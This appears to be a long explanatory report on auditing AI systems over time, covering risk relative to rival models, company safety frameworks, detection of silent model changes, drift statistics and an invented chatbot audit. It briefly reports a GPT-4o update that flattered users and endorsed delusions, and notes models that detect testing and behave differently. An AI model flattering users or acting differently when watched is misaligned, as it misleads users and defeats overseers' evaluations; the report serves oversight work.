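Under a fixed baseline, an eleventh model that added no fraud would still fail after the first ten releases, and blocking it would help nobody. A fixed baseline keeps total risk down if every company must follow it from the start, but if only one must, that company may bear most of the burden while total risk keeps rising. A moving baseline can therefore be right for a single company's decision but a poor rule for the whole industry.

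To argue for counting rivals, a company also has to establish that the rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, which it may not know. Williams and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic wasn't sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic would presumably know less about a competitor's model.

If a rival's model is more dangerous, a company that wants to lower its own safeguards has to show that doing so wouldn't do much harm. Lowering them could still help criminals who haven't heard of the rival model or find it too awkward to switch. Criminals might also get more from using both models than from either alone.

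The argument that a model adds little risk when similar models are already available is weakest for accidents. If a chatbot gives a suicidal person terrible advice, it matters that another company's chatbot would have done the same only if that person would otherwise have used the other one. Many users wouldn't have, so two bad chatbots will probably hurt more people than one.

Williams and colleagues contrast AI with European transport, where one principle requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Comparing new systems with good existing ones raises standards, but the same kind of reasoning lowers them when an AI company compares itself with the least careful developer.

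### What companies do about rivals

According to Williams and colleagues, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if it rigorously confirmed that a rival had released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would also have to conclude that the change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version divided AI safety and security experts.

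*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, so the clause may not remain in it. It also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead, which helps explain why a company might not want to be the only one with that overhead.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar exception. The version in force since July 2026 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If Anthropic judges that risk across the industry is high but goes ahead partly because of what rivals are doing, it must publish an analysis of how its models and protections compare with theirs. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it.

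Some of Anthropic's other commitments become stricter when its competitors are safer. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have contained catastrophic risk, it promises to match or exceed their protections, and to delay its most capable models until it can. An auditor would need evidence about several companies to check whether this promise applies.

The policy centre GovAI, which also published the brief by Williams and colleagues, discusses the 2026 rewrite in its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

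Meta's 2025 framework counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would count as critical, because criminals could use the other one. Williams and colleagues say it's unclear how Meta applied the test in practice, and Meta has since published a newer framework.

Companies also use fixed baselines. For help with known biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares a model with the tools available in 2021. A footnote in Anthropic's policy gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for new chemical and biological weapons. These baselines keep a dangerous ability from looking ordinary just because several companies now sell it. But companies use them to help decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.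 A company could accept that its model has crossed one and still cite its rivals when deciding how to respond.

An auditor could avoid some of the confusion by reporting, in each audit, both the risk added since a fixed date and the risk that would disappear if this model were removed. This still leaves open how much total risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists the lack of clear methods for deciding this as a limitation of company frameworks.

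### Defences that improve with AI

AI also helps defenders. Anthropic's 2024 plan included using a small, cheap model to scan conversations and a stronger one to examine anything suspicious. As the monitoring models improve, this arrangement may catch more misuse, even of an older product.

In cybersecurity, a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers exploit them or help the software's makers fix them. Which side gains more depends partly on how fast each acts. If attackers need 10 days to exploit a newly published flaw and a company takes 30 days to install the fix, the company is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts these times to 2 and 5 days, the exposure falls to 3 days, even though the attackers are five times faster. These numbers are invented, but an auditor could collect real ones for the organisations that a model's misuse is most likely to affect.

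A model's marginal risk can even be negative. In the fraud example, the first model originally added 20 successful frauds a year. If banks had also used it to stop 25 frauds a year that would otherwise have succeeded, withdrawing it would have led to five more successful frauds a year.

Averages can hide increases in risk for some organizations. A hospital with old equipment might still take 30 days to install a fix after AI has cut the time attackers need from 10 days to 2. The period in which it is exposed would rise from 20 days to 28, even as another company became much safer.

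## How auditors tell whether the served model has changed

Providers can change what they serve under a model's name, sometimes without telling anyone. An auditor who comes back after six months may be testing a different system under the same name.

A company that builds on someone else's model usually reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Each request includes a model name, and the provider decides what runs under that name. Version drift happens when the name still refers to the same model but the provider changes how it serves that model, for instance by adding a filter or altering a default setting. Product drift happens when the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the name.

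Providers document both version drift and product drift, as Mika Facchini shows in *Auditing a Moving Target*. In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights, which was version drift. In October, Google disclosed in a changelog that it was sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was product drift. Nothing in the model's replies revealed the switch.

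An alias is a general name that a provider redirects to newer models over time, and Mistral warns that this can affect users without notice. A pinned name should denote one fixed version. Facchini found four providers that offer pinned names. Of these, only Anthropic promises without restrictions that the version will stay the same, and that promise doesn't cover its infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI acknowledges that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output.

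Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and again in June. According to Facchini's summary of their study, they found large differences between the two tests in how the same model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and OpenAI never disclosed when or how it had updated the models.

### A bad update that release tests missed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and acknowledges that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including emotional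 over-reliance. OpenAI began reversing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI admitted in the same post, which the blogger lennxa reposted, that it hadn't caught the problem before launch. One cause was that the company had given too much weight in training to users' immediate thumbs-up ratings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI had retrained GPT-4o and kept the name, so the change was arguably product drift, although the company called it an update. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. An audit of "GPT-4o" could therefore describe any of several models, depending on the audit's date.

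An auditor who tested ChatGPT in the middle of April and again in the middle of May would have missed the episode. An auditor who tested it on 27 April would still have needed questions that test for flattery. Many safety tests consist of dangerous requests, which might have shown no difference.

### The same audit a year later

Facchini asked models to play a venture capitalist and decide whether to invest in a language-learning app, and how many euros. Each prompt contained a short pitch and the founder's name and university. The founder had one of 36 names, chosen to suggest a gender and one of six origins, and had attended either an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country. With 25 repeats of every combination, one run took 5,400 requests.

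Facchini did this in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with five extra pitches in the last wave. The three waves took 248,400 requests over 13 months.

Only one of the four models in the first wave was still available a year later under the same name and through the same service. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini used. OpenAI still served GPT-4.1 under its pinned name, but in October 2026 it announced plans to shut the model down in January.

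GPT-4.1 offered more money to founders from elite universities in both years, but the premium fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. Facchini measured the premium with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual amounts vary. It fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and was 0.38 when Facchini repeated the test five weeks later.

The elite premium was one of nine effects that Facchini tracked. The others concerned the founder's gender and origin and the university's country. A joint test of all nine found that the overall pattern differed between the two years (p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, chance would produce differences this large in about one in 200 studies. But no single effect had clearly changed once Facchini grouped the answers by founder name and corrected for testing nine effects. The fall in the elite premium had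 a p-value of 0.084 before the correction and 0.585 after it. A premium for French names fell from 0.30 to zero, but that change wasn't statistically significant after the correction either.

Grouping by name matters because the 5,400 requests use only 36 names, so they are not independent. If GPT-4.1 responds unusually to one name, it may do so in all 150 requests that contain it. Treating every request as independent would make the fall in the elite premium statistically significant, but that result would describe these 36 founders, not founders in general.

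There is fairly good evidence, all from one task, that something changed, but much less evidence about what it was. Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it served GPT-4.1 or silently swapped the model, because the outputs look the same either way. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so they can't explain the change. However, Facchini's program didn't record which model answered in 2025, and OpenAI's billing records no longer go back that far, so only the saved code shows that it was GPT-4.1. Facchini also settled on the theory and the main hypotheses after collecting the first two waves, which makes the joint test less convincing than if the prediction had come first.

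### What happened to the successors

Companies that had built on the retired models would probably have moved to newer ones from the same provider. Facchini compared each original model with its successor.

| Older model and successor | Elite premium in euros | Elite premium as Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
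| DeepSeek-V3.1 and V4 Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

The overall pattern of effects differed in all four pairs. For the elite premium, only DeepSeek's change remained statistically significant after correction for every comparison across the pairs. Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day but tested the other successors a year after the originals, so those later comparisons mix the effect of the new model with the effect of the year between tests.

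The choice of unit can change whether a premium appears to have risen or fallen. Mistral's premium fell when measured in euros but more than doubled when measured as Cohen's d, because the new model's offers varied much less. OpenAI's premium nearly doubled in euros but fell slightly as Cohen's d.

An auditor who repeats the same measurement can miss a bias that has shifted from one decision to another, as it did between two DeepSeek models. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. In the newer model, the gaps were 33 points and about €9,000. An auditor who compared only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by about two-thirds.

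The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. The premium was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, and in October it was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares the bias, but that a measurement of it applies only to one model on one date. If so, an old audit can still be a decent guide to a bias that most models share, even after its numbers stop applying.

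Providers give little warning before they withdraw a model. In the documents Facchini read, the stated notice periods for generally available models were two to three weeks at Together AI, 60 days at Anthropic, and six months at OpenAI and Mistral. Google stated none for stable versions. In practice, OpenAI gave only three months for GPT-4.1, as did Mistral for Mistral Large 2411. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't say why it had shortened the period. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay stable. All of these notice periods are shorter than the year for which employers in New York City can rely on a bias audit. Facchini would rather have a provider's changes trigger new audits.

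### Changes within weeks

In Facchini's study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed faster than GPT-4.1. Its elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 between September and October 2026, and this increase did remain significant after correction. But Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so he couldn't tell how much a model's score normally varies from run to run. Researchers can measure that variation by asking the same questions every day.

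For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example by adding "I am a Democrat". Some answers, such as forecasts of the winner, could reasonably change during the campaign, while others, such as explanations of how the election works, should have stayed much the same. Another 32 questions, on subjects like mathematics and medicine, were unrelated to the election. If a model without internet access starts giving different answers to questions whose answers should be stable, and keeps doing so, somebody has probably changed the system or the way the researchers query it.

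To compare long written answers, Cen and colleagues used software to turn each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far each day's answer was from the model's average answer to that question. Some models changed suddenly and stayed changed. One of these changes, on 2 October, coincided with the date when OpenAI switched the name GPT-4o from a May version to an August one.

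Another step, on 3 September, affected several Claude and GPT models at once, and the researchers don't know why. Two rival companies are unlikely to have updated several models on the same day. The study's queries to a third company, Perplexity, also moved to a different model on that date, so a change in the researchers' own software may be a better explanation. Auditors should record changes to their testing software so that they don't mistake the effects for a change in the served model.

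Many of the shifts were mild. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to forecast the vote by gender both before and after 3 September, but in slightly different words. Cen and colleagues warn that the size of the distances they measured is not meaningful, so the study is better at showing when answers changed than how much. The study cost them about $33,000, plus $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google.

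Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, used ordinary chat interfaces and collected scores, which are easier to compare. Twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026, he asked five chatbot configurations to rate the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions on a scale from −5 to +5, and of 15 hypothetical reforms on a scale from 1 to 5.

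Two identical requests on the same day produced ratings of the presidential actions that differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Asking again the next day with the items in a new order added 0.08 to 0.20 points to that difference, probably because of the new order. Waiting 25 days instead of one added another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except with Mistral's chatbot, so for the other chatbots reordering the items probably mattered about as much as the longer wait.

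Against this slow drift, Vasilyev found three abrupt changes:

- On 27 September, Mistral moved his account to a new version of its chat product. The average confidence of its ratings of presidential actions fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5, and its comments became about three times as long. In the interface, the main sign of this was a renamed option.
- On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the date its knowledge ended, instead of January. Its comments were about 16% longer on those days, and it rated the reforms as less beneficial.
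- On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral. At its highest effort setting, 14% of its ratings of presidential actions were zero, compared with 2.5% on the other days before 22 September. Nothing in the interface or in what the model reported about itself gave this away.

Vasilyev picked the five Opus days by looking at the data, which makes it easy to mistake chance for a pattern. He therefore also compared all the days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September with all the days after, a split that didn't depend on his choice. Of 12 measures, 11 still differed significantly.

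An auditor who tested Opus 5 only on 16 September would have described a more hesitant model than the one people used for most of the month. Facchini collected each of the first two waves in a single day, so a temporary state like this could also explain some of those differences. Spreading an audit over a week or two would reduce the chance that a few unusual days determine the result.

| | Cen and colleagues | Facchini | Vasilyev |
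|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Mostly APIs | APIs | Chat interfaces |
| Timing | Almost daily for four months | Three waves over 13 months | Twice a day for 30 days |
| Questions | 573 on the election in 22 wordings, plus 32 unrelated | One investment task, with six pitches in the last wave | 40 presidential actions and 15 reforms |
| Drift | Sudden steps, with no meaningful overall size | GPT-4.1's elite premium fell by 0.10 standard deviations in a year | 0.06–0.14 points between day 1 and day 25, except for Mistral |

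### Telling a change from noise

An auditor who finds more failures than last time has to work out how easily chance could have produced them. In an invented example, a system fails 40 of 1,000 test questions in one audit and 60 of 1,000 in the next. The standard test divides the difference between the two failure rates by the amount such a difference typically varies by chance:

**z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

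Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates (4% and 6%), n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions, and p is the failure rate in both audits combined (5%). This gives a z of about 2.05, which is above 1.96, the cutoff for significance at the usual 5% level, so the system seems to have got worse.

The result is much weaker evidence of a change if it was the most striking of nine comparisons. With nine independent comparisons and no real changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37% (1 − 0.95⁹). The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by nine, which raises the required z to about 2.77. The Holm correction, which Facchini used, starts with the same threshold and relaxes it for later comparisons. The rise from 40 to 60 does not meet that starting threshold.

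A statistically non-significant result doesn't show that the system is unchanged. If the true failure rate had risen from 4% to 6%, an audit of this size would detect the increase at the corrected threshold only about a quarter of the time. Each audit would need about 3,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Facchini also tested for stability directly and could rule out a change of 0.20 standard deviations in five of the nine effects, but could not rule out a change of 0.10 in any of them.

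If both audits use the same 1,000 questions, the auditor can learn more by checking which answers changed. Failures could rise from 40 to 60 because the system still fails the original 40 questions and now fails 20 more. Every change is then for the worse, which would rarely happen by chance. Failures could also reach 60 because the system fixed 30 of the original failures and added 50 new ones, which looks more like noise. Dividing the net change by the square root of the number of changed answers gives a z of about 4.5 in the first case, which passes the corrected threshold, and 2.2 in the second, which does not.

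### Looking again and again

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who runs an independent test every week at the 5% threshold has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the provider changes nothing.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a sequential test that keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the auditor looks at the results. Vadlamani and colleagues recommend tests of this kind as a basis for monitoring deployed systems.

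A simplified version works like a series of bets. In this invented example, the accepted failure rate is 4%, and the auditor bets that it has risen to 8%. The auditor starts with one point. Each failure doubles the score (8 ÷ 4), and each pass multiplies it by about 0.96 (92 ÷ 96). If the failure rate is still 4%, these multipliers average exactly 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain points. The chance of ever reaching 20 points is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The auditor can therefore check the score after every question and raise the alarm if it reaches 20.

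Ten failures in the first 100 questions would bring the auditor to about 22 points. If the failure rate has doubled to 8%, the alarm typically comes after roughly 180 questions. Detecting a rise to 6% would take about 1,900 questions.

The points also shrink while the model is unchanged, so in this simple version, a change takes longer to detect if it follows months of normal results. The auditor can restart from one point periodically, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who follows nine measures still needs to correct for testing nine at once.

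The 2024 test compares two models' behaviour instead of using a fixed failure rate, and it lets the auditor set a tolerance for changes too small to matter. Without a tolerance, a test with enough data would flag trivial differences.

### Checking which model is answering

A full audit is expensive, so an auditor may first want a cheaper check of whether the provider is still serving the same model. Asking the model isn't reliable. Sonnet's reports about its own knowledge happened to reveal a change, but Opus's didn't.

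If the auditor has a trusted copy of the model, they can compare it directly with the served one. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), the auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to the copy, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. Models choose words partly at random, so the answers don't have to match word for word, but each kind of answer should be about as common in one set as in the other. The project released a million answers from five models, including some from quantized versions, which store a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run.

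A dishonest provider might recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids recognisable patterns. For each ordinary prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the API and many from the trusted copy, then ranks the API's answer among the copy's. If there are 99 answers from the copy, an answer from the same model is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. If the API's answers land in the bottom ten places for 30% of the prompts, the provider is probably serving something else.

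*API-TAIL* (2026) calculates how likely the claimed model would have been to write each of the API's answers, then counts the suspiciously unlikely ones, so auditors don't need to generate answers for comparison. It also allows for legitimate differences in settings and serving software, because the same weights can give different outputs on different software.

All three methods require a copy of the model, so outsiders can use them on models with public weights but not on closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude, unless the company helps. Outsiders can still compare a closed model's current API outputs with its earlier ones.

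*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an experiment that checked 189 endpoints for changes every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is a particular model as one provider serves it. The researchers recorded the probabilities that models assigned to a single piece of output text. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected models with public weights, whose users might reasonably expect more stability. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to share details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

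*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It searches for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to give two different outputs, because a tiny change to the model can make one of them much more common. In tests, it worked about as well as methods that use probabilities, and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that doesn't use them.

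These tests can show that something has changed but not whether the change matters. Harmless maintenance might trigger one. A test that uses ordinary prompts might also miss a new filter that affects only requests about weapons. A test like this would probably have detected OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o within hours, but it would not have shown that the new version flattered users.

### Separating the model from the tools and the questions

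To separate the effect of better tools from a change in the model, an auditor can run the new tools on an archived copy of the old model. These numbers are invented:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Archived model | 10% | 25% |
| Current model | Not tested | 18% |

Failures rose from 10% to 18% between the two audits. The new tools added 15 percentage points and the change of model removed 7, so the provider had made the model safer even though the failure rate rose. A reader who compared only the two audits might blame the provider for the increase.

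Testing the current model with the old tools is also worthwhile. If it failed 9% of the time, the new tools would add 9 points to its failure rate, compared with 15 for the archived model. Switching from the archived model to the current one would lower the failure rate by 1 point with the old tools and by 7 with the new ones. The total increase is still 8 points, but how much of it is attributed to the tools depends on which change the auditor counts first.

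Archived models are often hard to get. Anthropic promises to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists, but this helps auditors only if Anthropic lets them run the models. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an auditor could still run DeepSeek-V3.1 without Together AI's help. Weights alone may not be enough to reproduce the old system, which also included a system prompt, filters and settings. For the same reason, Facchini recommends that auditors preserve their own prompts and scoring rules.

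An audit's questions can also change. A fixed set makes audits comparable, but it goes out of date, and providers can train models for it, just as they can for known attacks. When Joe Biden left the presidential race in July 2024, Cen and colleagues added questions about Kamala Harris and kept the ones about Biden so they could continue tracking those answers. They also note that using a fixed set prevented them from searching for questions that would bring out a model's worst behaviour.

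New questions can be easier or harder than the ones they replace. When Facchini tried six different pitches, the largest elite premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest for every model except GPT-5.6 Sol. That model's premium changed sign depending on the pitch. GPT-4.1's premium on the original pitch had changed by a factor of only about 1.3 in a year. Replacing the pitch between the first two waves could easily have hidden that change or made it look much larger.

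An auditor can combine the two approaches by keeping a private core of old questions, adding new ones each time, and running the new ones on both the archived and current models. Suppose the archived model failed 8% of the old questions and the current model fails 12% of the new ones. If the archived model also fails 12% of the new ones, the increase is probably due to harder questions rather than a worse model. If the archived model is no longer available, only the private core can show whether the model's failure rate has changed.

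## What auditors examine in each round

A repeat audit starts from the previous one. The auditors list what the last conclusion depended on and record what has changed since. They then gather evidence, rerun the old tests, add new ones and revise their estimate of the risk. Finally, they state a conclusion with conditions and an expiry date.

Juniper is an invented chatbot, and all figures about it are also invented. Its maker sells it as a general assistant for adults, and the first auditors find it acceptably safe for general use. A year later, many teenagers use it for emotional support.

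### What the last conclusion depended on

The second audit is easier if the first left behind a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. It consists of a claim, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

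Juniper's maker claims that the chatbot responds safely to people in distress. The evidence is a test in which Juniper answered 10 of 500 messages (2%) badly. The argument is that these messages resemble what distressed users write. The first auditors wrote them in an adult's voice and tested each one separately, which was reasonable if few teenagers used Juniper and most people asked one question and left.

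The model is still the same a year later, but much of what the first auditors assumed is no longer true.

| Assumption in the first audit | A year later |
|---|---|
| 2 million people use Juniper each week | 5 million do |
| 3% of users are under 18 | 20% are |
| People in distress send a single message | Many teenagers continue the same conversation for weeks |
| Juniper forgets each conversation when it ends | A new memory feature carries details over |
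| People reach Juniper only through its own app | A homework program for schools also uses it |

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends stating such limits from the start. It reviews a Google DeepMind safety case on whether a model can scheme, meaning secretly pursue its own goals. The reviewers point out that nobody can tell what a safety case covers without a definition of the system. They want developers to specify the model version, deployment setting and capability thresholds outside which the case no longer holds.

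Assumptions about people need particular care. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* warns that wrong assumptions about how people will interact with a system often lead to failures, and that some assumptions will stop holding once the system is in use. The first auditors may also have made assumptions without noticing, such as that Juniper's users would have other people to talk to. The second auditors can look for these by going through the old tests and asking what assumptions each one relied on.

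### Finding out who uses the system now

Juniper's maker doesn't know how old its users are. At the first audit, it relied on the ages they gave when they signed up. It now has software that guesses age from a user's writing, and the software labels 24% of users as under 18. In a trial with volunteers of known age, it recognised 80% of the teenagers but also labelled 10% of the adults as teenagers. The auditors can correct for these errors:

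**true share = (labelled share − share of adults mislabelled) ÷ (share of teenagers recognised − share of adults mislabelled)**

This gives (24% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%), or 20%. The auditors then run the same software on logs from the time of the first audit. It labels 12.1% of those users as under 18, which corrects to 3%. The corrected teenage share has therefore risen almost sevenfold, while the uncorrected share has roughly doubled. The correction works only if the software makes errors at the same rate on real users as on volunteers. It may not, since teenagers who want to avoid restrictions have a reason to write like adults.

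Many companies know little about who uses their AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a gap in current monitoring. The report, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. One workshop participant said that whether the users are children, doctors or people in elder care "changes the stakes".

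### What the second auditors ask for

The new users and features give the second auditors reason to request evidence that the first auditors did not seek.

| Evidence | First audit | Added in the second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Number of users and most common topics | Topics, length and time of conversations by estimated age |
| Complaints | Number of serious incidents | Complaints by age, and any changes in how users can complain |
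| Safeguards | How often the crisis filter is triggered | A random sample of conversations that did not trigger it |
| Interviews | The maker's safety staff | The homework company, teenagers, parents and school counsellors |
| Field studies | None | Repeated surveys of teenagers, including those who quit |
| Tests | 500 single messages | Long conversations with the memory feature switched on |
| Other models | None | Rival and open models that teenagers might switch to |

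### Usage logs and private conversations

Usage logs show how large numbers of people use a system. Juniper's logs show that 360,000 teenagers ask it for emotional support in a typical week, often after midnight. The logs don't show what happens to these teenagers afterwards. One who stops writing may have recovered, moved to another chatbot or come to harm.

Auditors would learn more by reading the conversations, but some are extremely private, such as a teenager's messages about self-harm. Rao and colleagues note that companies may not be able to share logs legally without users' consent. Deleting names doesn't fully protect users, because software that detects personal information mostly misses sensitive content such as sexual stories, and the times and details of someone's activity can help identify them.

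A company can instead use software to sort conversations by topic and give auditors only the totals. Anthropic's Clio, for example, produces aggregated summaries of how people use Claude. Such summaries can hide small groups. If Juniper's maker reports only topics that at least 1,000 users discussed, the auditors won't learn that 400 teenagers asked how to hide an eating disorder. Lowering the minimum to 100 would reveal the group but make it easier to identify someone in it.

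Rao and colleagues quote limits that Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on Clio. The tool can't establish for certain what a user intended, its findings may not apply to other AI systems, and chat data don't directly show AI's full effects on society.

Auditors also have to trust the software that writes the summaries. To check it, a few auditors could read a random sample of conversations from users who consent, label the topics by hand and compare their labels with the software's. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors see sensitive material on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Users who consent may differ from those who refuse, so this check could miss the most private topics.

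### Incidents and complaints

Juniper's maker received 12 complaints involving teenagers in the month before the first audit and 90 in the month before the second. But the number of teenage users grew from 60,000 to 1 million, so complaints fell from 2 to 0.9 per 10,000 teenage users. Juniper may have become safer for each teenager, or the newer users may be less likely to complain.

Rao and colleagues note that people may not report a problem if reporting is too much trouble or they don't know that they can. Pop-up surveys have a different bias, because mostly unhappy people answer them. Public incident databases each use their own criteria, and what gets into them depends heavily on news coverage.

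Incident reports are much better at showing that a failure can happen than at showing how often it does. One well-documented case in which Juniper encouraged a 14-year-old to skip meals would justify a new test. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may never appear in an incident report.

### Whether the safeguards still work

Juniper has a filter that detects signs of serious danger and shows the user a crisis line. It flagged 2,000 of 100,000 conversations in which teenagers sought emotional support. Reviewers confirmed that 1,800 of these were serious, so nine in ten flags were correct.

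To find out what the filter misses, the auditors take a random sample of 1,000 from the other 98,000 conversations. Reviewers find 10 serious ones, which suggests about 980 among all 98,000. The filter therefore missed about 35% of the serious conversations (980 of 2,780). Because the estimate rests on only 10 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 50%.

The model may still have responded well in many of the conversations the filter missed. Flagging a conversation doesn't always help, since some teenagers may find the crisis message cold and learn to avoid the words that trigger it. The filter would then flag fewer conversations, and its maker might mistake this for a fall in distress.

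### Interviews and field studies

Auditors can learn from interviews why teenagers use Juniper and what they do with its advice. A school counsellor may tell them that pupils now come to her later, after months of talking to a chatbot. But people who agree to an interview aren't typical, and a teenager may not know whether Juniper has made them lonelier. Auditors can use what they hear to decide what to measure, but they shouldn't treat 30 interviews as a survey.

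Companies that build on a model often know things its developer does not. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers don't know how people use their models unless the deployer monitors use and shares what it finds. Here the deployer is the company behind the homework program, which may know whether any teacher reads the alerts its software sends about pupils in distress.

*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) proposes separate audits of the company that develops a model, the model before release, and each application that uses it. The application audits are continuous and cover effects over time. The homework program would need its own audit under this plan, because a good result for Juniper's app doesn't show that a school responds to alerts.

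Field studies follow people in ordinary life and can measure things like sleep, loneliness and time with friends, but they are slow. A participant in one of the NIST workshops complained that an organisation can take months to approve a study, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with people. If auditors start a survey of teenagers at the second audit, they may have no results until the third. A cheap precaution would be to recruit a small panel of users at the first audit and add people from any group that grows.

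*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises companies to track important risks even if they can't yet measure them. Juniper's second audit should list emotional dependence as an open question. If the auditors leave it out for lack of data, readers may assume they looked for it and found nothing.

### New tests, and a look at other models

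The auditors rerun the 500 old messages to compare the two rounds statistically, and Juniper again answers 2% of them badly. They also run 300 long conversations in which adult actors play teenagers whose mood worsens over several days. Juniper handles 15 of these (5%) badly, so the true rate is plausibly between roughly 3% and 8%.

The new tests show what Juniper does under conditions the auditors chose. Actors may not write like real teenagers. Rao and colleagues also warn that some models have detected when they were being tested and may behave differently at other times. The auditors can compare the test replies with the real conversations they have permission to read. If Juniper is noticeably more careful in the tests, the 5% is probably too low.

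The company could also cheat if it knew the test questions. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments where the company can't observe or influence the auditors' tests. The non-profit OpenMined has tried software for evaluations that protect both sides' confidential information with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in production.

The auditors should also test the rival and open models that teenagers might use instead. If Juniper's maker banned everyone under 18, some teenagers would move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. A scan can show how those models respond, but not how many teenagers would switch to them. Finding that a rival is worse also would not show that Juniper is safe.

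Lee and colleagues describe a government pilot with a similar comparison problem. An AI system replaced one of two human reviewers who scored suppliers' bids, and there were no definitively correct scores to check it against. The researchers therefore measured marginal risk by comparing the human-AI pair with a pair of human reviewers.

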